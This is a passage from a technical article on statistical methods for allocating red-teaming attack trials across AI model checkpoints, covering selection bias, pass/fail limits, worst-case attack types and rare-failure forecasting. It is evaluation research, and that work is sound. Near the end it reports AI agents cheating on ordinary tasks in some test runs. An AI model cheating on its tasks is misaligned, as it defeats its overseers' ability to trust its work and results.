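Under both equal allocation and OCBA, the checkpoint the developer chooses tends to look safer than it is, because luck in testing makes a checkpoint more likely to have the lowest observed rate. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck? (2026)* describes the same problem on public leaderboards. In the worked example with 400 trials per checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's observed rate is on average about 0.3 percentage points below its true rate.

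The bias is much worse when the developer chooses the wrong checkpoint. When B beats A, B's observed rate averages about 2%, although its true rate is 3%. The developer then releases B and reports an attack success rate close to A's true rate.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not protect against this. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports a simulation in which one candidate was clearly better than the rest. Standard 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 94% of the time when the selection was right, and never when it was wrong. When all candidates were equally good, 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value less than 1% of the time. Coverage falls that low only with many candidates, and with five equally safe checkpoints it would be about 77%.

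The other bias comes from using early results to decide where later trials go. Suppose a checkpoint has bad luck in the pilot, and more attacks succeed than its true rate would predict. OCBA then gives it few further trials because it appears far worse than the best checkpoint, so its observed rate tends to stay too high. If the same checkpoint has good luck, it gets more trials, which pull its observed rate back towards the truth. Averaged over both cases, the checkpoint looks less safe than it is. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens under a broad class of allocation rules. They call the bias negative because they studied outcomes for which higher is better, whereas a lower attack success rate is better here.

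Their example, adapted to red-teaming, has two checkpoints that each get one trial. A third trial goes to the checkpoint with the better result, or to the first if they tie. If both have a true attack success rate of 20%, the first checkpoint's observed rate averages 26.4%. It misses the third trial only when the attack on it succeeds and the attack on the other fails, and then its observed rate stays at 100%.

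Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula for the bias of a particular candidate's observed average:

bias = −(covariance of the observed average and the number of trials) / (average number of trials)

Under equal allocation, the number of trials is fixed, so its covariance with the observed rate is zero, and the observed rate of any checkpoint named in advance is unbiased. Under OCBA, a rival's share of the trials falls as its observed rate rises. For a distant rival, the covariance is therefore likely to be negative, which would bias its observed rate upward.

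The direction of the bias is less clear for the leader. The theorem of Nie and colleagues assumes that a better record never reduces a candidate's chance of further trials. OCBA can violate this assumption, because a lower observed rate also lowers the leader's estimated variance, which can reduce its share of trials.

Both biases distort the comparison between the released checkpoint and the rejected ones. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that a discarded candidate tends to look worse than it is, even when the testing procedure overestimates candidates on average. A developer that doesn't correct the final rates for these biases will therefore tend to overestimate how much safer the released checkpoint is, and may also overestimate the harm a training change did.

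### Fresh trials on the chosen checkpoint

The simplest remedy is to reserve some trials, use the rest to choose a checkpoint, and run the reserved trials on that checkpoint. The developer reports only the results of the reserved trials. Neither bias affects these results, because they had no influence on the choice and their number was fixed beforehand.

In the worked example, the developer could reserve 400 trials for the checkpoint it chooses and divide the other 1,600 equally. Each checkpoint would then get 320 trials before the choice, and B's chance of looking safer than A would rise from 18.2% to 20.9%. The reserved trials would give the developer an unbiased estimate of the released checkpoint's attack success rate. If that checkpoint were A and 8 of the 400 attacks succeeded, the 95% interval would run from 0.9% to 3.9%. If the developer had wrongly chosen B, the reserved trials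 would show a rate near 3% but wouldn't reveal that A was better.

Fresh trials on the winner also don't correct the estimates for the rejected checkpoints. Nie and colleagues describe a more thorough version that pairs each trial used to guide the allocation with a second one used only for estimation. This gives an unbiased estimate for every candidate but uses half the budget. In their tests with small budgets, the mean squared error of the estimates was 1% to 35% higher than without the split. Other methods correct the winner's estimate statistically. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds some randomness to the selection and then accounts for it in the estimate.

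The old results may be safe to reuse in one case. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer that has already chosen a checkpoint and wants to know whether a later update improves on it. The chosen checkpoint's old score makes it look safer than it is, so the developer is less likely to accept an update that doesn't help. Reusing the scores can double the number of paired comparisons. But the argument applies only to the comparison with the update, and the old score would still be a misleading estimate of the chosen checkpoint's safety.

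### The cost of 400 trials on E

Defenders of OCBA can reply that tidy records don't justify equal allocation, since most of E's 400 trials contribute almost nothing to the choice. The waste grows with the number of checkpoints. *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* (Imbens, Qin and Wager, 2025) gives the error exponent of equal allocation among K candidates with normal outcomes and a common variance σ² as gap²/(4Kσ²), where the gap is the difference in means between the best candidate and its closest rival. Adding five hopeless checkpoints to the original five would halve the exponent, even though the choice between A and B would be no harder.

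They also answer the argument that a developer who knows nothing should test equally. With at least three candidates, they prove that a simple elimination rule always has a higher error exponent than equal allocation, and the rule needs no estimate of any variance. For five checkpoints and 2,000 trials, it works as follows:

1. Run just over 1,250 trials, divided equally, so that each checkpoint gets about 250.
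2. Drop the checkpoint with the highest observed rate.
3. Divide the remaining trials equally among the other four.
4. Choose the one with the lowest observed rate over both rounds.

The gain is modest. A and B finish with about 437 trials each instead of 400, and B's chance of looking safer than A falls from 18.2% to 17.2%. The developer can also drop three checkpoints at once if the first round takes just over 1,500 trials. That leaves A and B with about 550 each and cuts B's chance to 14.4%, but the first round has up to about a 2% chance of eliminating A. The total probability of wrong selection is then at most about 17%, compared with 19% under equal allocation.

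The first round has to be long enough, or the rule can lose its advantage. Wang and colleagues found that Successive Rejects, an older elimination method, does slightly worse than equal testing on three candidates with success rates of 50%, 30% and 30%, where the highest rate is best. Equal testing works best when all the rivals are about equally far behind, because no candidate is an obvious one to drop. When one rival is close and the others are far behind, as in the worked example, elimination does much better, according to *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration (2025)*.

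The proof by Imbens and colleagues does not strictly cover attack trials, because their outcomes are not normally distributed and their variances differ. But they also simulated a case with rare successes, based on a fundraising experiment in which 2% of people gave money. The elimination rule did about as well as equal allocation with small samples and better with large ones.

Elimination also keeps much of the benefit of equal testing. If the developer drops E after 250 trials and 50 successful attacks, the 95% interval for E's attack success rate runs from about 15% to 25.5%, only slightly wider than the interval from 400 trials. So a developer that has three or more checkpoints and distrusts its variance estimates does not have to test every checkpoint equally to the end.

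## The case for asking a question other than which checkpoint is best

Equal testing, elimination and OCBA are all ways of finding the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate, but that checkpoint may still be unfit for release. If the developer can tolerate an attack success rate of at most 1%, all five checkpoints in the worked example are too easy to attack, and a method that reliably picks A only identifies the least bad of them. If the developer can tolerate 4%, A and B are both acceptable, and choosing B instead of A does far less harm than releasing E.

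The developer could instead test each checkpoint against a limit, minimize the damage from a wrong choice, measure every rate to a chosen precision, or judge each checkpoint by its worst results. The developer would divide the 2,000 trials very differently for each of these aims.

### Passing or failing against a limit

In simulation research, feasibility determination is the task of sorting candidates into those that meet a limit and those that don't. Szechtman and Yücesan (2008), in *A New Perspective on Feasibility Determination*, study how to divide a fixed budget to minimize the expected number of wrong verdicts.

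Suppose the developer sets a limit of 4%, so that A and B should pass and C, D and E should fail. A verdict is wrong when the observed rate falls on the other side of the limit from the true rate. How fast the chance of that shrinks depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the limit L and the true rate p:

KL(L, p) = L log(L/p) + (1 − L) log((1 − L)/(1 − p))

KL(L, p_i) is the large-deviations rate function from Glynn and Juneja's analysis, evaluated at an observed rate equal to the limit L. It is zero when the true rate p_i equals the limit and grows as p_i moves away from it. As in their analysis, the best split makes every checkpoint's chance of error shrink at the same exponential rate. That rate is the checkpoint's share of the trials multiplied by its KL divergence, so the best shares are proportional to 1/KL(L, p_i).

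| Checkpoint | True rate | KL divergence from the 4% limit | Share | Trials out of 2,000 | Trials under OCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.0079 | 7% | 148 | 799 |
| B | 3% | 0.0016 | 38% | 753 | 963 |
| C | 5% | 0.0011 | 52% | 1,042 | 175 |
| D | 10% | 0.0253 | 2% | 46 | 47 |
| E | 20% | 0.1107 | 1% | 11 | 16 |

A's share falls from 40% to 7% because the developer now compares each checkpoint with a fixed limit instead of with A. C gets more than half the trials because it is only one point above the limit and its outcomes vary more than those of B, which is equally close. For normally distributed outcomes, Szechtman and Yücesan give each checkpoint a share proportional to its variance divided by its squared distance from the limit. OCBA uses the same rule to divide trials among the leader's rivals, but measures distance from the leader's rate.

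A developer that used OCBA's shares for this purpose would often misjudge C. C would have an observed rate of 4% or less about 35% of the time with 175 trials, compared with about 6% of the time with 1,042 trials.

Like OCBA's shares, these do poorly when the budget is small, because they leave very few trials for D and E. With 2,000 trials, the developer can expect about one wrong verdict in every three rounds of testing, and equal allocation does no worse. With 10,000 trials, the developer can expect about one in every 500 rounds, compared with one in 40 under equal allocation.

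The developer also has to estimate how far each checkpoint is from the limit. Szechtman and Yücesan tested an algorithm that estimates the best shares as it runs, using five candidates with success rates between 85% and 98% and a required minimum of 95%. It took 50,000 initial observations, 25 times the developer's whole budget, and then reached the best shares within 10,000 more. Their theory also excludes any candidate whose true rate is exactly at the limit, because no amount of testing could settle whether it passes.

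The method counts both kinds of error equally, which is a bigger concern for safety because releasing C would probably be worse than rejecting B. The developer could pass a checkpoint only if one with a true rate of 4% would be unlikely to do as well, say with a chance below 5%. With 400 trials, that means at most nine successful attacks. A would pass this test 72% of the time and B only 24%, even though both true rates are below the limit. Solow, Szechtman and Yucesan (2021), in *Novel Approaches to Feasibility Determination*, propose methods that classify candidates at a confidence level the user chooses, with as few simulation runs as possible. The methods also allow several limits at once, so a developer could set one for jailbreaks and another for prompt injections.

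### The most capable checkpoint that is safe enough

A developer can set a limit on how easily a checkpoint can be attacked, then rank the checkpoints that meet it on something else. Developers usually want a capable model, and the safest checkpoint may be less useful than one slightly easier to attack. Constrained versions of OCBA look for the candidate with the best main score among those that meet the limit, when the developer has to estimate both the score and whether the candidate meets the limit. Xiao, Chen and Lee (2017), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Ranking the Top Designs with Stochastic Constraints*, extend this to ranking several of the best candidates.

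Suppose C is the most capable of the five checkpoints, followed by B, A, D and E. With a 4% limit, the right choice is B. The developer might wrongly choose C if it passes by luck, so C needs many attack trials. B also needs many, because the developer can choose it only if it passes. A would pass easily, and the developer would choose it over B only if it looked more capable, so A mostly needs capability tests. The developer would choose D or E only if they looked both safer and more capable than they are, so they are the least urgent to test.

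This approach suits a developer that treats safety as a minimum standard. It does not distinguish between a checkpoint just below the limit and one far below it, so it would choose B over A even if B were only slightly more capable.

### How much a wrong choice costs

The probability of wrong selection has the opposite fault, because it counts every mistake equally. Choosing B instead of A raises the attack success rate by one percentage point, while choosing E raises it by 18. If attackers make a million attempts, that is 10,000 extra successes with B and 180,000 with E.

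Expected opportunity cost takes this into account by multiplying each checkpoint's gap by the chance of choosing that checkpoint and adding up the results. He, Chick and Chen illustrate the difference with money in *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization*. Being wrong 99% of the time at $1 per mistake costs 99 cents on average, which is less than the $10 average cost of being wrong 1% of the time at $1,000 per mistake.

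With 2,000 trials in the worked example, OCBA and equal allocation have almost the same probability of wrong selection, but OCBA has a much higher expected loss. When equal allocation chooses wrongly, it nearly always chooses B, and the average loss is about 0.2 percentage points. OCBA chooses B less often, but with only 47 trials on D and 16 on E, it sometimes chooses one of those instead. Its expected loss is about 0.9 points, more than half of it from E. These figures use exact binomial probabilities for D and E because the normal approximation overstates their risk.

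He and colleagues modify OCBA to reduce this cost. Their procedure, OCBA-EOC, keeps an estimate of the expected loss from each rival, which is

s [φ(z) − z Φ(−z)]

where s is the standard error of the difference between the leader and the rival, z is their observed gap divided by s, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Before each round, the procedure estimates how much a few more runs on each candidate would reduce the sum of these losses. It then runs more trials on the candidate that offers the largest reduction.

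Suppose the developer had followed OCBA's shares and the observed rates matched the true ones. By this formula, one more trial on E would reduce the expected loss about 700 times as much as one more trial on B. The procedure would test E next because E's rate is still very uncertain after 16 trials and choosing E would cause a large loss.

He et al. ran both versions on five problems with a pilot of at least ten runs per candidate. The table shows how many runs each method needed to reduce the expected cost to a set level.

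| Problem | Equal | OCBA | OCBA-EOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 designs, equal variances | 3,420 | 990 | 930 |
| 10 designs, worse ones noisier | over 5,000 | 2,300 | 1,920 |
| 10 designs, better ones noisier | over 50,000 | 38,310 | 36,840 |
| 10 designs, nine equally good rivals | 4,450 | 2,890 | 3,010 |
| 5 inventory policies | over 500 | 190 | 180 |

Ordinary OCBA comes close to the new procedure in every row. The theory predicts this for large budgets, because a gap multiplies the chance of an error by a fixed number, while extra trials shrink that chance exponentially. The largest proportional saving, about 17%, comes in the problem where the worse designs are noisier, as they are in attack trials when rates are below 50%.

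A developer may therefore not need a new procedure to avoid the largest mistakes. If it gave every checkpoint at least 50 trials and left the rest of OCBA's division almost unchanged, the expected loss in the worked example would fall from about 0.9 points to about a third of a point. The extra trials on D and E would use less than 2% of the budget.

### Letting the costs set the budget

OCBA-EOC still takes the number of trials as given. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that neither the budget nor the acceptable chance of error should be fixed without considering what trials and mistakes cost. Their approach, economics of selection, minimizes the sum of the two:

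total cost = cost of the trials + expected opportunity cost

For a simple comparison with known variances, they calculate the number of trials that minimizes the worst-case total cost. The worst case is a true gap of about 0.75 standard errors, because mistakes do little damage when the gap is smaller and are rare when it is larger. At that gap, the developer chooses wrongly 23% of the time and the expected loss is 0.17 standard errors.

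Their result also covers two checkpoints with unknown rates. Let c be the price of a trial, w the cost of one percentage point of attack success, and σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations in percentage points. If the trials are divided in the best proportion, the standard error of the difference is (σ_A + σ_B)/√N for a total of N trials. The total cost in the worst case is then cN + 0.17w(σ_A + σ_B)/√N, which is lowest when

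N = [0.17w(σ_A + σ_B) / 2c]^(2/3)

The standard deviations of A and B are 14.0 and 17.1 points. If a trial costs $10 and a percentage point costs the developer $100,000, the formula gives about 890 trials for the two checkpoints together. If a percentage point costs $1 million, it gives about 4,100. These prices are invented, but the number of trials grows as the two-thirds power of the cost of a percentage point, so a developer whose mistakes become ten times as costly should run between four and five times as many trials.

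Chick and colleagues also compared their methods with OCBA and others on problems with five candidates. OCBA had a fixed budget of 3,200 units of money, and the price of one observation varied from 1/16 of a unit to 64 units. No method had the lowest total cost in every case. A version that runs a pilot, estimates the variances and then sets the remaining sample sizes did reasonably well in all the problems, and it is the two-stage method they recommend.

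The fully sequential version is closer to OCBA. It estimates how much the next observation on each candidate would reduce the expected loss, and stops when no reduction would justify the cost of an observation. This worked well when the worse candidates were noisier, which is the usual pattern in attack trials. But when observations cost little, or the best candidate was the noisiest, the method often stopped too early, because it considers only the next observation, which may be worth little even when a hundred more would change the decision.

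The approach requires putting a price on successful attacks, which is hard. Chick and colleagues point out that England's health authorities already convert health gains into money when they decide whether to adopt a treatment. AI developers have no comparable standard, and a successful attack could produce anything from an insult to instructions for a weapon. A developer that can't settle on a price can still calculate the expected loss in percentage points, as in the worked example, and use it to compare ways of dividing a fixed budget.

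### Measuring every rate precisely enough

A developer that wants to publish a rate for each checkpoint, or find out which training change did harm, needs good estimates more than it needs to know which checkpoint is best. AISI's optstop tool is designed for this purpose and ends testing when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how the two rules work.

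The precision rule stops testing when the credible interval is narrower than a width the user chooses. A credible interval is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, 97% by default, given the data and the statistical model. A width of five percentage points means the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way. The stabilization rule covers cases where reaching the chosen width would take an impractical number of trials. It fits a line to the most recent interval widths and stops testing when the line is nearly flat, unless the widths are starting to fall faster.

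The tool applies these rules to single test items and to groups of items, such as all the results of one model on one task. A developer could treat each checkpoint's results on one set of attacks as a group. Testing could then stop early on some prompts while continuing for the checkpoint as a whole.

The precision rule divides trials in nearly the opposite way to OCBA. If trials are independent and a normal approximation replaces optstop's full model, the number of trials needed for an interval of a given width is proportional to the variance. For a width of five points, A would need about 150 trials, B 220, C 360, D 680 and E 1,210. That totals about 2,600, so the developer would have to accept slightly wider intervals to stay within 2,000. E gets nearly half the trials because its rate is the hardest to measure, although it is the easiest checkpoint to reject. With so few trials on A and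 B, B would look safer than A about 27% of the time.

When the success rate is close to zero, a short run with no successes can produce a very narrow interval. At a true rate of 0.5%, the same approximation calls for only 37 trials, and 83% of runs that short would contain no successful attack. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilization rule five times stricter. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, meeting the target then takes about 25 times as many trials, or roughly 940.

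Pilditch tested the tool on three types of score at three levels of performance, with 2,000 planned trials in nearly every case. Each test ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped, so that Pilditch could compare the shortened result with the full one. Savings ranged from 57% to 97% across all nine cases. For success-or-failure scores, which attack trials produce, savings were between 59% and 84%, and the estimates changed by 0.6 percentage points on average.

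Those results provide little evidence about a model that attackers rarely defeat. The lowest success rate in the test was about 5%, so the test never triggered the extra caution that applies below 1%, which Pilditch checked separately. A shift of 0.6 points also matters more when two checkpoints differ by only one point. In simulations of the statistical model for success-or-failure scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, and Pilditch warns that coverage can also fall short near 0% and 100%.

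AISI suggests that evaluators first apply the tool to finished tests or run it alongside a full test. A developer with several checkpoints could then see whether stopping early would have changed its choice of checkpoint as well as the individual estimates.

### Judging a checkpoint by its worst type of attack

All the rules so far score a checkpoint by its average over a mix of attacks. An attacker is free to use only the type that works best. Suppose the developer tests four types in equal numbers:

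| Checkpoint | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 2% | 6.5% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

A has the lower average, but an attacker who knows which type works best will succeed more often against A than against B.

Robust OCBA chooses the candidate with the best worst-case score across a set of possible scenarios. *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation with Input Uncertainty* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) developed the method for simulations with uncertain inputs, such as the pattern of customer demand. In red-teaming, the scenarios would be types of attack.

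Five checkpoints and four attack types make 20 combinations, so equal allocation would give each one 100 of the 2,000 trials. Gao and colleagues show that most of these combinations hardly matter. To reject a rival, the developer needs to find only one attack type that works better against it than any type works against the best checkpoint. The best checkpoint has to be tested against every type, because any of them could turn out to be its worst. With k checkpoints and m attack types, there are k + m − 1 important combinations, or eight in this example. If B is the best by this standard, these eight are B under all four types and each of the other four checkpoints under its own worst type.

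In tests with normally distributed outcomes, robust OCBA beat equal allocation on every problem. In one case with five designs, three scenarios and about 2,300 runs, it chose correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% for equal allocation. In another with ten designs, ten scenarios and about 7,700 runs, it chose correctly almost every time, compared with 88% for equal allocation. The advantage tended to grow with the size of the problem, since a larger table has more combinations of design and scenario that the developer can neglect.

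*New Additive OCBA Procedures for Robust Ranking and Selection* (Wan, Li and Hong, 2024) presents a method that is simpler than robust OCBA and works better. With five checkpoints and four attack types, robust OCBA adds up the possible errors from 16 comparisons, which pair every attack type on the best checkpoint with the worst attack type of each rival. The later method needs only seven comparisons. It compares the best checkpoint's worst attack type with that checkpoint's other three types and with the worst type of each of the four rivals. This turns the task into an ordinary OCBA problem with eight candidates, so the usual formula applies.

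Wan and colleagues found that their procedure outperformed the earlier one, especially on large problems. They also found that giving each new batch of trials to the combination furthest below its target share could work very badly, so they spread each batch over all the combinations still below their targets.

For red-teaming, the main limitation is that the developer can only identify the worst type among the attacks they thought to test. A new kind of jailbreak could reverse the ranking again. The types also need sensible definitions, because splitting attacks into many narrow categories leaves few trials for each, and one may look terrible by chance.

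### Rare successes at the scale of real use

Even within one type of attack, the most effective prompt may succeed far more often than the average one. For example, two checkpoints might each fail on 1% of attack trials. Against the first, every prompt works 1% of the time, while against the second, one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who finds the prompt that always works can keep reusing it. But if each trial uses a new random prompt, the two checkpoints produce the same attack success rate and the same variance, so neither OCBA nor equal allocation can distinguish them.

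*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with this problem by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The researchers estimate this probability from repeated responses or, for a specific harmful answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then use the highest values found in testing to forecast the highest value among the far larger number of prompts users will send.

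The forecast works as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores from the test prompts.
3. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the fraction that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000.

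The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. If the line holds, the highest score rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, the more dangerous error for a safety decision, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to every prompt's score, instead of just the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time.

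The budget test mentioned earlier compared two attacking models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method saw 100 to 1,000 attack prompts from each and forecast which model would produce the most effective prompt. It was right 63% of the time, against a baseline of 54%. When the models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

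The overall gain is modest, and the choice was between attackers rather than checkpoints. A developer could compare the forecasts for A and B in the same way, but the forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten, so the developer could not use them to distinguish two similar checkpoints. The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. The method is therefore better suited to warning the developer that a checkpoint with no failures in testing may still fail in wide use.

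### When several checkpoints pass and one must ship

None of these alternatives makes ranking unnecessary. Expected opportunity cost and robust OCBA still pick a winner, but they change what counts as a bad mistake or a good score. A pass-or-fail test doesn't rank the checkpoints, so the developer still needs a ranking when more than one passes. If the limit is 6%, A, B and C all pass, but the developer can release only one. If the three are equally capable, A is clearly the best choice, because about 20,000 out of a million attacks would succeed against it, compared with 30,000 against B and 50,000 against C.

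Trials that were enough to reach the verdicts may not be enough to make this choice. With the shares for a 4% limit, A gets only 148 trials, and B would look safer than A about 22% of the time, compared with 9% under OCBA's shares. A developer that expects several checkpoints to pass should therefore reserve some trials to compare those that do. If only two pass, it can divide the reserved trials equally between them.

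## What happens when the variances must be estimated from few successes

OCBA's shares for the five checkpoints were based on their true attack success rates. In practice, the developer has to estimate those rates from a pilot. OCBA with estimated rates and variances is called the plug-in rule. Because this rule acts on early results that equal allocation ignores, the case for concentrating trials begins to conflict here with the case for equal testing.

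According to Wu and Zhou, simulation researchers commonly recommend a pilot of 5 to 20 runs per candidate. Twenty runs are enough to roughly estimate the variance when each run measures a quantity such as a factory's daily output. But if a model resists 98% of attacks, 20 attack trials will usually all fail, and the estimated variance will be zero.

### A pilot without a single success

Suppose each of the five checkpoints gets 20 pilot trials. The chance that all 20 attacks on A fail is 0.98^20, or 67%. If they do, A's observed success rate is zero, and so is its estimated variance, because 0 × (1 − 0) = 0.

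OCBA's formula sets the leader's number of trials by multiplying its standard deviation by a sum over the rivals, so a leader with a standard deviation of zero gets no trials. The plug-in rule therefore treats a checkpoint with no successful attacks in 20 trials as perfectly known, and it stops testing the checkpoint that the developer is about to release. If that checkpoint is A, the choice is right, but the evidence for it is very weak, because the 95% interval for its attack success rate still runs from 0 to 17%.

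The clean record may also belong to the wrong checkpoint, as in this pilot:

| Checkpoint | True rate | Successes in 20 trials | Estimated variance | Share of the next trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 0.0475 | 37% |
| B | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 5% | 1 | 0.0475 | 37% |
| D | 10% | 2 | 0.0900 | 18% |
| E | 20% | 4 | 0.1600 | 8% |

The rule spends the other 1,900 trials on A, C, D and E. B gets no more trials, so its observed rate stays at zero. A's rate will fall towards 2% but can't reach zero, because one attack has already succeeded. The developer therefore selects B, and would do so even with a budget of two million trials instead of 2,000.

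This happens quite often. The chance of a clean record in 20 trials is 67% for A, 54% for B, 36% for C, 12% for D and 1% for E. For B to have the only one, B must show no successes while each of the others shows at least one:

0.54 × (1 − 0.67) × (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 10%

The same calculation gives 4.7% for C, 1.2% for D and 0.1% for E. In about 16% of pilots overall, the only checkpoint with no successful attacks is a wrong one, and the error is then certain.

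Ties are even more common. In 59% of pilots, two or more checkpoints have clean records. One of them becomes the leader, and for each of the others the formula divides the estimated variance by the square of the gap, which gives 0/0. If the program treats 0/0 as zero, it stops testing every checkpoint with a clean record and must finally choose among them at random. The probability of wrong selection would then be at least 53%, however large the budget.

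A programmer might instead put a small minimum on variances and gaps to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose A and B both have no successful attacks and the other three checkpoints have the results in the table. If both minimums are 0.001, A and B together get 98% of the next trials. If the minimum variance is lowered to 0.000001 and the minimum gap stays at 0.001, A and B get 6%. The allocation then depends almost entirely on the two minimums, which have nothing to do with the checkpoints.

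A larger pilot helps, but it has to be much larger:

| Pilot trials per checkpoint | Part of the 2,000 trials used | A has a clean record | The only clean record is on a wrong checkpoint | Two or more clean records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 67% | 16% | 59% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 36% | 17% | 11% |
| 80 | 20% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 200 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Going from 20 to 50 trials per checkpoint slightly raises the chance that the wrong checkpoint is the only one with no successes, because in many cases where several checkpoints were tied at zero, only one remains there. The risk becomes negligible only at about 200 trials per checkpoint, which uses half the budget.

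Even when every checkpoint has some successes, the shares are very unstable if those successes are few. Suppose that after 80 trials each, A has two successes and B has three. B's weight in OCBA's formula is 231. With one more success, its weight would be 76, and with one fewer, the two would be tied and the weight would be infinite. These errors are less serious than those that occur when the leader has no successes, because then the leader gets no more trials that could correct its estimate. Here every checkpoint still gets some trials, so later results can correct the shares.

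### Models that attackers rarely defeat

The rates in the worked example are not unusually low. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, puts the chance that a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at 1.4% and 2.9%. Astra is an OpenAI model. In Gray Swan's November 2026 public red-teaming competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, at 0.3% per attempt.

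If a checkpoint's attack success rate is 0.3%, 20 pilot trials would show no successes 94% of the time, and 200 would show none 55% of the time. A developer would need about 1,000 trials on that checkpoint to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Low rates also occur when nobody is attacking. The tracker's best-known figure is 0.8%, the share of runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks and the lowest of 20 models. This isn't an attack success rate, but a developer choosing the checkpoint that cheats least would face the same statistical problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. Five runs of a variant with a true rate of 0.8% would show no cheating 96% of the time. The intervals are correspondingly wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an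 interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

### Adding imaginary trials

The usual statistical remedy for a count of zero is to smooth it. The developer starts with a Beta prior, a distribution over possible rates that two numbers, a and b, describe. They work as if the developer had already seen a successes and b failures before testing began. After s successes in n trials, the smoothed rate is

(s + a)/(n + a + b)

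With a = b = 1, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any trials, zero successes in 20 trials gives an estimated rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. The estimated variance is then 0.045 × 0.955 = 0.043 instead of zero. Another common choice, a = b = ½, gives a rate of 2.4% and a variance of 0.023.

Here is what smoothing with a = b = 1 does to the pilot in which B had the only clean record:

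| Checkpoint | Successes in 20 trials | Smoothed rate | Share without smoothing | Share with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9.1% | 37% | 28% |
| B | 0 | 4.5% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 1 | 9.1% | 37% | 28% |
| D | 2 | 13.6% | 18% | 10% |
| E | 4 | 22.7% | 8% | 4% |

B still leads, but it now gets more trials than any other checkpoint. If the shares stayed the same for the remaining 1,900 trials, B would get about 560, and roughly 17 of those attacks would succeed. The developer would learn that B's rate is near 3%, and A would have a fair chance of overtaking it. The choice of prior makes little difference here, as B's share is 25% with a = b = ½.

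Smoothing also lets the formula handle ties. Two clean records of the same length still have a gap of zero, but the variance is now positive, so the formula gives 0.043/0 instead of 0/0. The tied checkpoints get infinite weight relative to the rest, and the developer should divide the next few trials between them. If B then has ten more clean trials, its smoothed rate falls to 1/32, or 3.1%, which breaks the tie.

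The developer can also use smoothed rates for the final choice. If OCBA allocates 16 of 2,000 trials to E and all 16 attacks fail, E's smoothed rate is 1/18, or 5.6%, instead of zero. A, with 16 successes in 799 trials, would have a smoothed rate of 2.1%, so the developer would choose A.

When true rates are very low, the imaginary trials affect the estimate more than the real ones do. A checkpoint with a true rate of 0.1% and no successes in 200 trials gets a smoothed rate of 0.5%. This does little harm to the allocation if most checkpoints have no successes, because the rule then mostly divides trials among the tied leaders. A developer with results from earlier models could choose a more realistic prior. Setting a = 1 and b = 49, for example, centres the prior on 2% and gives it the weight of 50 trials, so a checkpoint with no successes in 20 trials gets a smoothed rate of 1.4%. But if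 the new checkpoints are much easier to attack than the old ones, it will take more trials to overcome that prior.

### How candidates freeze when outcomes are normally distributed

A related failure occurs with normally distributed data, where estimated variances are never exactly zero. Wu and Zhou analysed a version of OCBA that starts with a fixed number of pilot runs per candidate, N₀, and then updates as results come in. They proved that its observed shares approach their targets as the budget grows, but that the probability of wrong selection still falls more slowly than exponentially.

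Their proof constructs a run of bad luck and works out how likely it is:

1. In the pilot, the second-best candidate looks best.
2. Every other candidate's results happen to lie so close together that its estimated standard deviation is tiny, on the order of 1/T for a budget of T.
3. OCBA takes these candidates to be almost perfectly known. Their target number of trials stays below the N₀ they already have, so they get no more. Wu and Zhou say that the algorithm "freezes" them.
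4. All the remaining trials go to the second-best candidate, which keeps its lead, and OCBA selects it.

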